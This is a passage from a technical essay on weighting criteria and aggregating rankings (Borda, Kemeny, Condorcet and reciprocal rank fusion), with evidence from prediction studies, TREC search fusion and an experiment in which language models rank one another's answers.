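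The user still has to supply the distances between criteria, and correlation alone is a poor measure of them. Richer countries tend to have longer life expectancy, but someone who cares about both income and health is not counting one thing twice. Including two surveys of the same opinion would count it twice. Two criteria are distinct if a person who cares about one has a further reason to care about the other.

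Even without copies, a list can have more than one set of equal weights, because someone has to decide whether to weight individual indicators or groups of indicators equally. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up table of ten countries with two environmental indicators (carbon emissions and use of materials) and three social ones (life expectancy, education and income). All the scores run from 0 to 1. If the five indicators have equal weights, country A comes first with 0.86, followed by E with 0.85 and B with 0.83. If the environmental and social groups have equal weights, the order is E with 0.87, B with 0.83 and A with 0.82.

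### How similar two weighted totals are

A formula shows how much a change of weights can matter to a weighted sum. Suppose an analyst has standardised the criteria by converting them to z-scores. Let u and v be two lists of weights, and let R be the table of correlations between the criteria. The correlation between the two weighted totals is

u'Rv / √(u'Ru × v'Rv)

where u'Rv means the sum of uᵢ × rᵢⱼ × vⱼ over every pair of criteria i and j, including each criterion paired with itself. The top of the fraction measures how far the two totals rise and fall together, and the bottom adjusts for how much each one varies. For example, with two uncorrelated criteria and weights in the ratios 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, the top is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the bottom is 5, so the correlation is 0.80.

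A second example compares equal weights on five criteria with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If every pair of criteria has the same correlation r, and each set of weights sums to 1, then u'Rv simplifies to r + (1 − r) × (u₁v₁ + … + u₅v₅). The sum of products is 0.2 when the equal weights are multiplied by either set, and 0.28 when the differential weights are multiplied by themselves. At r = 0.5, the correlation between the two totals is therefore 0.6 / √(0.6 × 0.64) = 0.97.

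| Correlation between any two criteria | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs of options in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 18% |
| −0.2 | 0.54 | 32% |

The last column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. When the criteria largely agree, an option that does well on the heavily weighted ones usually does well on the rest too, so the weights make little difference. When the criteria conflict, each option's good and bad results nearly cancel in the equally weighted total, and a modest change in the weights is enough to reorder the options. For five equally correlated criteria, the lowest possible r is −0.25, at which every option has the same equally weighted total.

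The formula also covers a weighted Borda count, because positions on every criterion have the same spread if there are no ties. It does not cover a Condorcet method, where a change of weights can change the winner of a contest only if it changes which groups of criteria form a majority. With five equal weights, any three criteria outvote the other two. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, six of the ten possible groups of three still win, three tie, and one (criteria 3, 4 and 5) loses. Contests that were 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 keep their winners. If the criteria are unrelated, the majority reverses in one pair of options out of 16 and becomes a tie in three out of 16, which is roughly as much change as in the weighted sum at r = 0.

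### Breaking a three-way tie

Weights can also break a tie, and the winner can depend on the method. Suppose three criteria rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. With equal weights, the options tie on the Borda count, and each of the three input rankings is a Kemeny ranking. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, in that order, the Borda count puts b first, while the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c.

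| | a | b | c | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight that prefers a to … | – | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Weight that prefers b to … | 0.35 | – | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Weight that prefers c to … | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.85 |

The majorities still form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a), as they do whenever every weight is below one half. Kemeny's method overrules the smallest majority, c over a, and ranks the options a, b, c with a support of 1.80, compared with 1.70 for b, c, a and 1.50 for c, a, b. The Borda count instead puts b first.

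In this profile, the support for each input ranking is 1 plus twice its weight, so Kemeny's method always chooses the ranking with the largest weight. Under the Borda count, b beats a whenever the criterion that ranks them b, c, a has more than a third of the weight. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the two methods choose different winners. With weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, both choose a. Moving 0.01 from the third criterion to the second makes b the Borda winner, while Kemeny's method still chooses a. Few people could defend a choice between 0.33 and 0.34, so it would be more honest to report such a result as a tie than to break the tie with weights.

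### Predicting a known outcome

The best-known case for equal weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In a "proper" linear model, an analyst fits the weights to past cases to predict an outcome as accurately as possible. An "improper" model uses weights chosen some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. Dawes compared these models with human judges on several data sets. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

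| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
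| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

In the psychiatric study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to predict whether later examinations would lead to a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis. In the Illinois study, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted grades from ten facts about each student, including test scores and ratings by other students. In the Oregon study, the admissions committee made the judgments, and the three criteria were a standard entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. For the ellipses, the experimenters computed each value by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. This formula wasn't a weighted sum of the three features, but an equally weighted sum still correlated 0.97 with it.

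For the random models, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights for each study and fixed only the sign, so that a higher score always counted in the direction they expected. The random weights did as well as the judges or better. Equal weights always did better than the random ones, and in the two student samples they also beat weights fitted to the data.

The table's five rows provide less evidence than five separate tests would. The two rows on Illinois grades use the same students, so they count as one test of the weights. The figure for the Oregon committee is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. Equal weights also did clearly worse in the largest study, the psychiatric one, probably because it had more data for fitting the weights. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per criterion before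 they beat equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric study had 78 per criterion, the Illinois study had nine, and the Oregon study had about 18, counting only the half of its sample used for fitting.

Adding up criteria works well because their errors partly cancel. If M standardised criteria each have a correlation of c with the outcome and r with one another, their equally weighted total has a correlation of c × √(M / (1 + (M − 1)r)) with the outcome. With five criteria and r = 0.5, this correlation is 1.29c. The analyst only has to choose relevant criteria and know in which direction each one counts. In Dawes's view, experts do this well but combine the criteria badly.

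Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out how badly equal weights could do compared with the correct weights. For k standardised criteria that all have a correlation of r with one another, and no negative weights, the squared correlation between the equally weighted total and any other weighted total is at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. It is lowest when the correct weighting puts everything on a single criterion. With five criteria, the lowest correlation (not squared) is 0.77 at r = 0.5 and 0.45 at r = 0, so equal weights are sure to give similar totals only when the criteria are well correlated with one another.

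Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated the average rather than the worst-case loss. If k criteria are standardised and uncorrelated, and each correct coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, using 0.5 for all of them loses an average of k/48 of the variance in the outcome, or about 4% for two criteria and 6% for three. (Wainer printed k/96, but the average squared distance from the middle of an interval of width 0.5 is 0.25/12, or 1/48.) The loss is small because it grows with the square of the error. For example, a single criterion with a correct coefficient of 0.9 explains 81% of the variance, and any coefficient from 0.8 to 1 explains at least 80%.

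Equal weights have a further advantage on new data because they are not estimated from a sample. Fitted weights reflect some of the sample's noise, and a few unusual cases can change them substantially. Wainer concluded that unequal weights are rarely worthwhile for prediction even when the correct ones are known. Einhorn and Hogarth would still use fitted weights when a large sample shows that the criteria differ. The psychiatric data support their view, since fitted weights explained 21% of the variance in diagnoses and equal weights explained 12%.

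Researchers have found similar results in forecasting and investment. Equal weights are so hard to beat when averaging several predictions of the same quantity that forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle" (*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, 2024). Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes a 2009 study in which DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated that an investor with 50 assets would need about 500 years of data before the theoretically best portfolio would reliably beat equal shares in all of them.

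### Choosing among the best options

All these studies predicted outcomes that could later be observed, such as students' grades or portfolio returns, so researchers could check which weights worked best. Dawes extended the argument to outcomes that exist but are hard to measure, such as how far a graduate student will fulfil their professional potential. This is reasonable, since the criteria are still evidence about a single thing. But when someone chooses between a cheap car and a safe one, the weights express how much they care about price and safety, and no later observation will show that the weights should have been equal.

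The options that matter also differ between predicting and choosing. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that the case for equal weights in prediction does not carry over to decisions, because only the options that no rival beats on every criterion have a chance of winning. Among these, doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another. Grades and exam scores may go together among all applicants, but an admissions committee does not need help deciding on applicants who are strong on both or weak on both.

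In McClelland's example, the options lie along a quarter circle, from the best score on one criterion to the best score on the other, and the two criteria have a correlation of −0.93. If the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25, an equally weighted total explains only about 12% of the variance in the correctly weighted total. Even so, choosing by equal weights loses only 10% of the value. The best option under the correct weights has scores of 0.95 and 0.32 and a value of 0.79, while the best option under equal weights scores 0.71 on both criteria and has a value of 0.71. Giving the larger weight to the wrong criterion would lose 40%.

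When there are more criteria, the conflict is spread over more pairs of them. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation between criteria among the options worth considering was close to the lowest possible for the number of criteria, which is −0.25 for five. The row for −0.2 in the earlier table therefore describes a choice among a shortlist of good options better than the row for 0.5 does. A correlation of 0.97 between two weightings' scores, calculated over a long list with many hopeless options, is weak evidence that the weightings would choose the same winner.

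McClelland also reports an example with real data, in which J. Robert Newman scored 24 cars using the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights for 11 features. The best car scored 68. Equal weights chose a car that scored only 59 on the club's weights, a loss of 13%. That percentage depends on where the scale starts, since adding 100 points to every car would reduce it to 5%. The 9-point difference is also a loss only if the club's weights are correct. But the example shows that equal weights can choose a car that the club itself considered clearly worse.

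Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from a decision about which bullet the Denver police should use. In 1974 the police wanted one that was more likely to stop an attacker, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available ones. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the goals equally. This led them to a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. Dawes considers this a success for simple addition.

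McClelland reanalysed the experts' ratings of 80 bullets on stopping power and low risk of injury. Only three bullets could win under any weights.

| Weight on stopping power | Winning bullet | Stopping power | Low risk of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | least harmful | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | compromise | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| above 0.54 | most powerful | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights narrowly choose the compromise. Someone who gave stopping power a weight of 0.55 would choose the most powerful bullet, which is also the most harmful. With a weight of 0.7, the compromise scores 0.45 and the most powerful bullet 0.70. A Condorcet method could never choose the compromise alone, because with only two criteria the heavier one decides every comparison, and equal weights leave all three bullets tied. The equal weights in Denver were thus a political settlement between two sides, not evidence that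 the two aims mattered equally. The settlement was sensible, since both sides could see that the chosen bullet was better than the existing one on both criteria.

### Setting unequal weights

Someone who decides against equal weights can use swing weighting to get weights that work as exchange rates, which is easier than asking for exact trade-offs. Asking people to rate importance or divide 100 points among the criteria does not give exchange rates, as the previous section explained. In swing weighting, the decision maker imagines an option with the worst score on every criterion and picks the criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and the other swings get points in proportion to their value. Dividing each swing's points by the total gives weights for scores on a min-max scale.

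Swing weights can undo a reversal caused by min-max normalisation. In the earlier example where B scored 4 on criterion 3, A won the plain sum by 35 to 34, but B won after normalisation. The gaps between the worst and best scores on the five criteria were 4, 2, 6, 3 and 3 points. If a point is worth the same on each criterion, the swing on criterion 3 gets 100 and the others get 67, 33, 50 and 50. The resulting weights are 0.22, 0.11, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17. With these weights, the normalised totals are 0.67 for A and 0.61 for B, so A wins, as in the plain sum.

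People may ignore the gaps between the worst and best scores and answer from a general sense of importance, like the earlier buyer who puts price first although the cars cost almost the same. The weights also apply only to the worst and best scores used in the questions, so if a new option extends the scale of a criterion, the analyst must ask again or keep the old end points.

Swing weights are unsuitable for a Condorcet method, because the size of a gap does not affect the tally. It makes more sense to ask which groups of criteria should outweigh the rest. An analyst might ask whether the agency would prefer a project that is better on criteria 1 and 4 to one that is better on the other three. If so, the weights of criteria 1 and 4 must add up to more than half of the total. A few such answers narrow down the weights, but sometimes no set of weights satisfies them all, and the decision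 maker must change an answer or use another method.

Many people can rank criteria by importance but cannot give them numerical weights. Several formulas turn such a ranking into weights. For five criteria, rank-sum weights are proportional to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and reciprocal weights to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The rank-order centroid method uses the same average described earlier for assigning points to positions. With m criteria, the one in position j gets a weight of (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/m)/m.

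The formulas can disagree about the winner. Suppose the agency decides that criterion 4 matters most, followed by 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| Formula | Weights, most important criterion first | Total weight of criteria 1 to 3 | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.600 | A |
| Rank-sum | 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13, 0.07 | 0.600 | A |
| Centroid | 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.503 | A |
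| Reciprocal | 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.474 | B |

B wins in every row under both the Borda count and the weighted sum of scores, because A would need more than 2/3 of the weight to win under the Borda count and more than 3/4 under the weighted sum.

Llamazares explains why the centroid does better than other formulas in simulations. Researchers draw the "true" weights at random from all those that respect the order of the criteria. The centroid is the middle of that set, so its totals are on average closest to the true ones. This way of drawing weights therefore favours the centroid. If people who put one criterion first usually mean that it matters slightly more than the next, the centroid exaggerates the difference, and rank-sum weights would be closer.

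McClelland's results suggest that, for a weighted sum, ordering the criteria correctly by importance matters more than the formula used to turn that order into weights. In the quarter-circle example, where the correct weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 gives at least 95% of the maximum value. Among the 24 cars, the same car came first under rank-sum weights as under the club's own weights. Equal weights are the right default only if the decision maker cannot say which criterion matters more.

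### Seventeen methods on one table

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on their ten made-up countries, using rank correlation to measure how closely each method's ranking matched that of the equally weighted mean. For some methods, they also used differential weights of 0.30 for emissions, 0.20 each for materials and life expectancy, and 0.15 each for education and income.

| Method | Weights | Correlation with the equally weighted mean | Top three |
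|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | equal | 1.00 | A, E, B |
| Geometric mean | equal | 0.97 | A, B, E |
| Copeland, Kemeny | equal | 0.95 | A, E, F |
| Mean | differential | 0.92 | E, B, A |
| Lowest score only | – | 0.88 | B, A, D |
| PROMETHEE | differential | 0.75 | E, B, F |
| Each country's own best weights | from the data | 0.56 | A, B, E and I tie |
| Principal component | from the data | 0.55 | C, A, D |

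Changing the weights moved the ranking about as much as changing the method did. The differential weights and the two Condorcet methods each changed the baseline rank of five countries. The difference between the correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 is too small to show that weights matter more, because da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about 0.1. PROMETHEE's correlation of 0.75 with the baseline reflects changes in both weights and method, and its correlation with the mean that uses the same weights is 0.90.

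A fell from first to third place despite a correlation of 0.92. A, E and B had baseline scores within 0.03 of one another, and E and B do much better than A on the two environmental indicators, whose combined weight rose from 0.4 to 0.5. The order of the lower-ranked F, D, G and H stayed the same.

The largest changes came from methods that take the weights from the data. The principal component is the weighted total that varies most across the countries. Because the social and environmental indicators conflict, it gave negative weights to the environmental ones, and country C came first despite having the worst emissions and use of materials. The other method gives each country the weights most favourable to it, much like Cook and Kress's method for candidates. Country I came joint first, although it has the worst score on all three social indicators. The analyst can set weights like these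 without making a value judgement, but the weights then don't reflect anyone's values.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues used Copeland's and Kemeny's methods without the differential weights. Applying those weights to the same data changes Copeland's ranking much more than the mean. The two environmental indicators then hold exactly half the weight, so Country I, which is best on both and worst on everything else, ties with all nine rivals. It rises from last place to fifth, but only to eighth in the weighted mean. Country A beat every other country under equal weights, but now ties with six of them and drops to joint third, behind E and F. The correlation between the weighted and unweighted Copeland rankings is about 0.69, compared with 0.92 for the two means.

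Moving 0.01 of the weight from income to emissions would make country I the Condorcet winner, and moving it the other way would make country I lose every contest. In the weighted mean, it would stay eighth in both cases. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues designed country I to be an extreme case, and few real tables will contain a country like it. But any Condorcet method can produce such a jump when criteria that agree with each other together hold close to half the weight, so analysts using one should check for such groups before settling on the weights.

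## Which method comes closer to the truth when there is a right answer?

Some rankings have a right answer. The doctors in the earlier example, who rank patients by urgency, are all estimating one true order, and so are search engines that rank the same documents by relevance. In these cases we can ask which method is most likely to recover that order, and sometimes we can check. The ten countries have no true order, because how much emissions matter relative to income is a question of values, so we can't test which of the 17 methods ranked them correctly.

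### Condorcet's model of error

Condorcet assumed that the options have a true order and that each voter compares them two at a time. The voter picks the better option in every pair with the same probability p, above 1/2, independently of other pairs and voters. If a voter's answers form a cycle, the voter starts again. Statisticians call this Mallows' model.

If a candidate order is the true one, each pairwise preference that agrees with it had probability p, and each that disagrees had probability 1 − p. Each additional agreement therefore multiplies the probability of the observed rankings by p/(1 − p), which is greater than 1. (Starting again after a cycle changes the probabilities by the same factor for every candidate order.) The observed rankings are thus most probable if the true order is the one that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, which is the Kemeny ranking. This makes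 the Kemeny ranking the maximum likelihood estimate of the true order. If all orders were equally likely beforehand, it is also the order most likely to be true. Young set out this argument in 1988. It holds for any p above 1/2, so the exact value of p need not be known.

In the running example, suppose that the five criteria are five judges who all try to rank the projects by the same quality.

| Possible true order | Preferences that agree, out of 15 | Probability if p = 0.6 | Probability if p = 0.55 |
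|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 | 41.9% | 29.4% |
| B, A, C | 10 | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| B, C, A | 9 | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| A, C, B | 6 | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| C, A, B | 5 | 3.7% | 8.8% |
| C, B, A | 4 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

### The most likely best option

The Kemeny ranking A, B, C is the most likely order in both columns, but A is not always the project most likely to be best. At p = 0.55, B is more likely to be best, since the two orders that start with B have a combined probability of 43.8%, compared with 40.2% for the two that start with A. At p = 0.6, A leads by 47.4% to 46.5%. A overtakes B at about p = 0.594.

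Condorcet's example with 81 voters showed the same switch, and Young found that the Borda winner is always the most likely to be best when p is close enough to 1/2. If we write p/(1 − p) as 1 + e, where e is tiny, the probability of an order with S agreements is roughly proportional to 1 + eS. We find how likely option a is to be best by adding this up over all the orders that put a first. In each of these orders, a is above every rival, so the number of agreements involving a always equals its Borda points. Any two other options are ranked one way in half of these orders and the other way in the rest, so they add the same amount whichever option is on top. The totals for different options therefore differ only because of their Borda points.

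The range of p that favours the Borda winner shrinks as the number of rankings grows. If 50 judges split in the same proportions as the five, the lead changes at p = 0.51 instead of 0.594. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, show that copying every ranking always moves the point where the lead changes towards 1/2.

For p close to 1, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* identifies the minimax winner as the option most likely to be best. Elkind and Shah think that Young's analysis was flawed because it seems to allow judges to hold cyclic preferences. Under Condorcet's model, the option most likely to be best when p is close to 1 is one that comes first in a Kemeny ranking. If both the judges' preferences and the truth can contain cycles, it is the option whose defeats have the smallest total margin. With three options and no ties, these answers are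 the same, so the correction matters only for longer lists.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, extended the result to shortlists. Their example was EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules and a laboratory can make only a few of each week's designs, so the shortlist needs to include at least one very good one. When the judges are unreliable, the options with the most Borda points form the shortlist most likely to include the best option. Taking the top of the Kemeny ranking did poorly in their experiments. If the aim is to get the first k places in the right order, the best method changes gradually from the Borda count at k = 1 to Kemeny's method when k covers the whole list.

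Procaccia and colleagues concentrate on unreliable judges because any reasonable method finds the truth from a few rankings when the judges are reliable. That is a good reason to use the Borda count when choosing one option based on rankings from a few poor sources.

### Other kinds of error

Condorcet's model uses the same p for every pair, however far apart the two options are. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* drops this assumption, and the most likely ranking then might not put the Condorcet winner first. In the running example, suppose a judge orders two options correctly with probability 0.6 if they are adjacent in the true ranking, and 0.7 if they are first and last. The most likely ranking is then B, A, C, even though A beats both B and C.

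One version of this model leads exactly to the Borda count. Suppose that each extra place between two options multiplies the odds of a correct comparison, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. If the odds are 1.5 for neighbours, they are 2.25 for options two places apart and 3.375 for options three places apart. The most likely order is then the one with the largest total when each pair's margin is multiplied by the number of places between the two options. Sorting the options by the sum of their margins, which is the same as sorting them by Borda points, always gives that order.

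Whether the Borda order or the Kemeny ranking is the better estimate therefore depends on how much less often judges misorder distant options than neighbouring ones. For three options and p = 0.6, Condorcet's model implies that judges order neighbours correctly 60% of the time and the top and bottom options 66% of the time, because starting again after a cycle removes some of the worst mistakes. The model behind the Borda count implies 63% and 75%. Few people know their sources well enough to tell which pair of figures fits them better.

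In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) started from the voting method and asked whether some model of error makes its result the most likely truth, assuming that voters err independently and with the same probabilities. They found that such a model exists for every scoring rule, both for the winner and for the full ranking. For the winner, their model makes the chance that a voter puts the best option in a given position proportional to 2 raised to the number of points for that position. With three options, the chances of first, second and third place are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for the Borda count and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for plurality voting. For each option, multiplying the chances of the positions voters gave it produces a number that grows with its total points, so the option with the most points is the most likely to be best.

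Copeland's method, minimax and ranked pairs do not qualify as best estimates of either the winner or the full ranking. If two separate groups of rankings each make the same result the most likely, that result is also the most likely for the two groups together, because their probabilities multiply. A method therefore fails if merging two groups that agree on a result can change it. Every Condorcet method can change the winner in this way, as the results on merging groups of criteria showed, so none of them is always the best estimate of the winner under any model of this kind. Kemeny's method qualifies only as an estimate of the full ranking.

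Qualifying is only weak evidence in a method's favor. Plurality voting qualifies under a model in which a voter ranking three options who doesn't put the best one first is as likely to put it last as second, which is implausible for most judges. Failing to qualify doesn't rule a method out either, because Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that every method qualifies if voters' errors need not be independent.

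The choice of points may matter little when the rankings are good. In *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016) studied cases where each person ranks only a few options, such as students ranking some of their classmates' exam papers. They found that well-known scoring rules put nearly all the pairs they checked in the correct order, on two sets of real rankings and many simulated ones.

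### Weights from reliability

Judges usually differ in reliability. If judge i orders a pair correctly with probability pᵢ, each additional pair on which a candidate order agrees with that judge makes the observed rankings pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as probable. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the most likely order is the Kemeny ranking with judge i weighted by log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for a judge who guesses, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 for 70%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%. A judge who is right 90% of the time outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Because these weights depend on the judges' accuracy, they can be factually wrong, unlike weights that express value judgments. The differential weights used earlier, 0.4 for the first criterion and 0.15 for each of the others, would be correct if the first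 judge were right about 75% of the time and the others 60%.

The weights can also be badly estimated. A judge who happened to be right on all ten test questions would get an infinite weight, so an analyst with few test cases should pull the estimates towards one another or use equal weights.

The formula fails when sources share errors. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time, while three others are right 70% of the time but always agree because they rely on the same report. The formula gives the three a total weight of 2.54 against 1.39 for the first judge, so they win every disagreement. But together they provide no more evidence than one of them, whose weight is 0.85, so the first judge is more likely to be right. Adding more judges who rely on the same report would make the overall ranking look better supported without making it more accurate.

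### Tests on search engines

Search results can be used to test these methods because people can judge which documents are relevant to a query. Each year since 1992, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has given research teams a list of queries and collected the documents their systems return, typically up to 1,000 per query. Assessors then judge relevance, and researchers reuse the results to test ways of merging lists.

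Montague and Aslam proposed Condorcet-fuse in *Condorcet Fusion for Improved Retrieval* (2002). Tallying every pair among thousands of documents is slow, so Condorcet-fuse runs an ordinary sorting algorithm and decides each comparison by a majority vote of the search systems. If every document in one group beats every document outside it, the group ranks above the rest. Within a cycle, the order depends on which comparisons the algorithm makes.

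Montague and Aslam drew random sets of 2 to 12 systems from three years of TREC and from a small collection of ten dissimilar systems. Condorcet-fuse did significantly better than the Borda count in all 22 comparisons. It also did better overall than CombMNZ on three of the four collections. CombMNZ is a standard method that adds up the systems' normalised relevance scores for a document and multiplies the total by the number of systems that found it. On TREC 3, CombMNZ did better at every set size. Their test counted how often each method was ahead, so the results do not show how large the differences were.

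Seven years later, Cormack and colleagues compared Condorcet-fuse with reciprocal rank fusion, the scoring rule that adds up 1/(60 + position) across the rankings. The table gives mean average precision. The first four rows use systems from TREC, and LETOR 3 is a collection for testing methods that learn to rank.

| Collection | Best single system | Reciprocal rank fusion | Condorcet-fuse | CombMNZ |
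|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 3 | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| TREC 5 | 0.317 | 0.339 | 0.321 | 0.324 |
| TREC 9 | 0.352 | 0.283 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| TREC 2004 Robust | 0.359 | 0.369 | 0.365 | 0.358 |
| LETOR 3 | 0.585 | 0.605 | 0.592 | 0.611 |

Reciprocal rank fusion beat Condorcet-fuse on every collection, by 1% to 6%. Cormack and colleagues suspect that Condorcet-fuse does worse because a bare majority of weak preferences can overrule a few much stronger ones. For example, a document that two systems rank near the top may be relevant even if most systems rank it slightly below another document.

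The two studies do not favour one family of methods over the other. Condorcet-fuse beat the Borda count but lost to reciprocal rank fusion, and both of those are scoring rules. The Borda count puts the same gap in points between every pair of neighbouring ranks, which suits a list of 1,000 documents badly because average precision depends mainly on the top of the list.

The differences between methods can also be small. Wu and Zeng, in *Condorcet fusion for blog opinion retrieval* (2012), merged random sets of 3 to 10 lists from the 191 that teams submitted to a TREC task on finding opinions in blogs. On average, reciprocal rank fusion beat the best single list's average precision by 10.7%, Condorcet-fuse by 10.5% and the Borda count by 10.1%. Trained weights made a much larger difference, raising Condorcet-fuse's improvement to 15.0%.

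To train the weights, Wu and Zeng took pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant document and recorded which systems ranked the relevant one higher. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weights that best separate correctly ordered pairs from wrongly ordered ones. Unlike the log(p/(1 − p)) formula, this method accounts for how much the systems' answers overlap. They trained on half the queries and tested on the other half.

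Montague and Aslam had used a simpler weight, each system's average precision on training queries. It improved results significantly in 15 of their 22 comparisons and worsened them significantly in four. All four were on the collection of ten systems, where the systems performed similarly and there were only five training queries. The earlier evidence on prediction also favours equal weights under those conditions.

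Their data also contain a clear case of shared errors. The best TREC 9 system scored 0.352, and the next three, all from the company Justsystem, scored between 0.266 and 0.280. The Justsystem lists had an average overlap of 0.79, where 1 means identical sets of documents, compared with an average of 0.16 for any two TREC 9 systems. When Montague and Aslam merged the best three systems, the two from Justsystem outvoted the better one, and performance fell. It recovered only once they merged six systems, when the Justsystem runs no longer held a majority. Dropping one system from any pair with an overlap above 0.66 removed nearly all of this dip and required no relevance judgements.

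Condorcet-fuse's performance can also vary substantially with the random choices its sorting algorithm makes, as Tyomkin and Kurland (2023) found in *Revisiting Condorcet Fusion*. A score from a single run may therefore be partly luck, although Montague and Aslam averaged most of their results over 200 random sets of systems. Tyomkin and Kurland proposed more stable versions that performed as well as the best methods of the time.

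The search technology tested in the TREC comparisons from 2002 to 2012 is now dated. Search engines today often merge two lists, one from keyword matching and one from a neural network that compares meanings. *Ranking-based Fusion Algorithms for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC)* (2025) describes the same combination for choosing a text's labels from a very large set, where the two kinds of system complement each other on common and rare labels.

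Jee's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Ranking Fusion Functions in Neural Ranking Models*, compared ways of merging two such lists on eleven collections. Weighted sums of the two scores gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, followed by reciprocal rank fusion. Condorcet-fuse generally did worse and was much slower. Its lower accuracy is expected with two equally weighted lists, because majority voting can order two documents only when both lists agree. Jee broke the ties with a weighted score sum. The weighted sums also benefited from a weight tuned on other queries, where these were available. The thesis is good evidence for using scores when merging two lists, but not for choosing a method to merge ten.

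### Ranking language models

People's preferences between AI models are another standard to test against. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six language models from 2024 answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without knowing which model had written which. The researchers merged the six rankings for each question and compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The table shows the average correlations on a set of general questions. Pearson's measure compares the models' positions, and Kendall's counts the pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings.

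| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda count | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Instant-runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |

Dodgson's method chooses the option that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent options in the rankings to become a Condorcet winner. Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny's method matches people best. It has the highest Pearson correlation, but Dodgson's method is slightly ahead on Kendall's measure. The correlations also had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across questions, so the 0.065 gap between Kemeny and Borda is weak evidence of a real difference. The negative figures for instant-runoff voting probably come from a coding error, since all six judges had positive correlations individually.

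The human standard is also rough because it is one overall ranking of the six models, and the model people like best overall may not give the best answer to every question. Three of the six judges were versions of GPT-4o, so they may share preferences that the other three cannot outvote. But the merged rankings mostly corrected errors peculiar to one judge. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average position of 3.0, while the other judges gave it 3.9. Its average position in the Kemeny rankings was 3.98 with its own votes and 4.02 without them.

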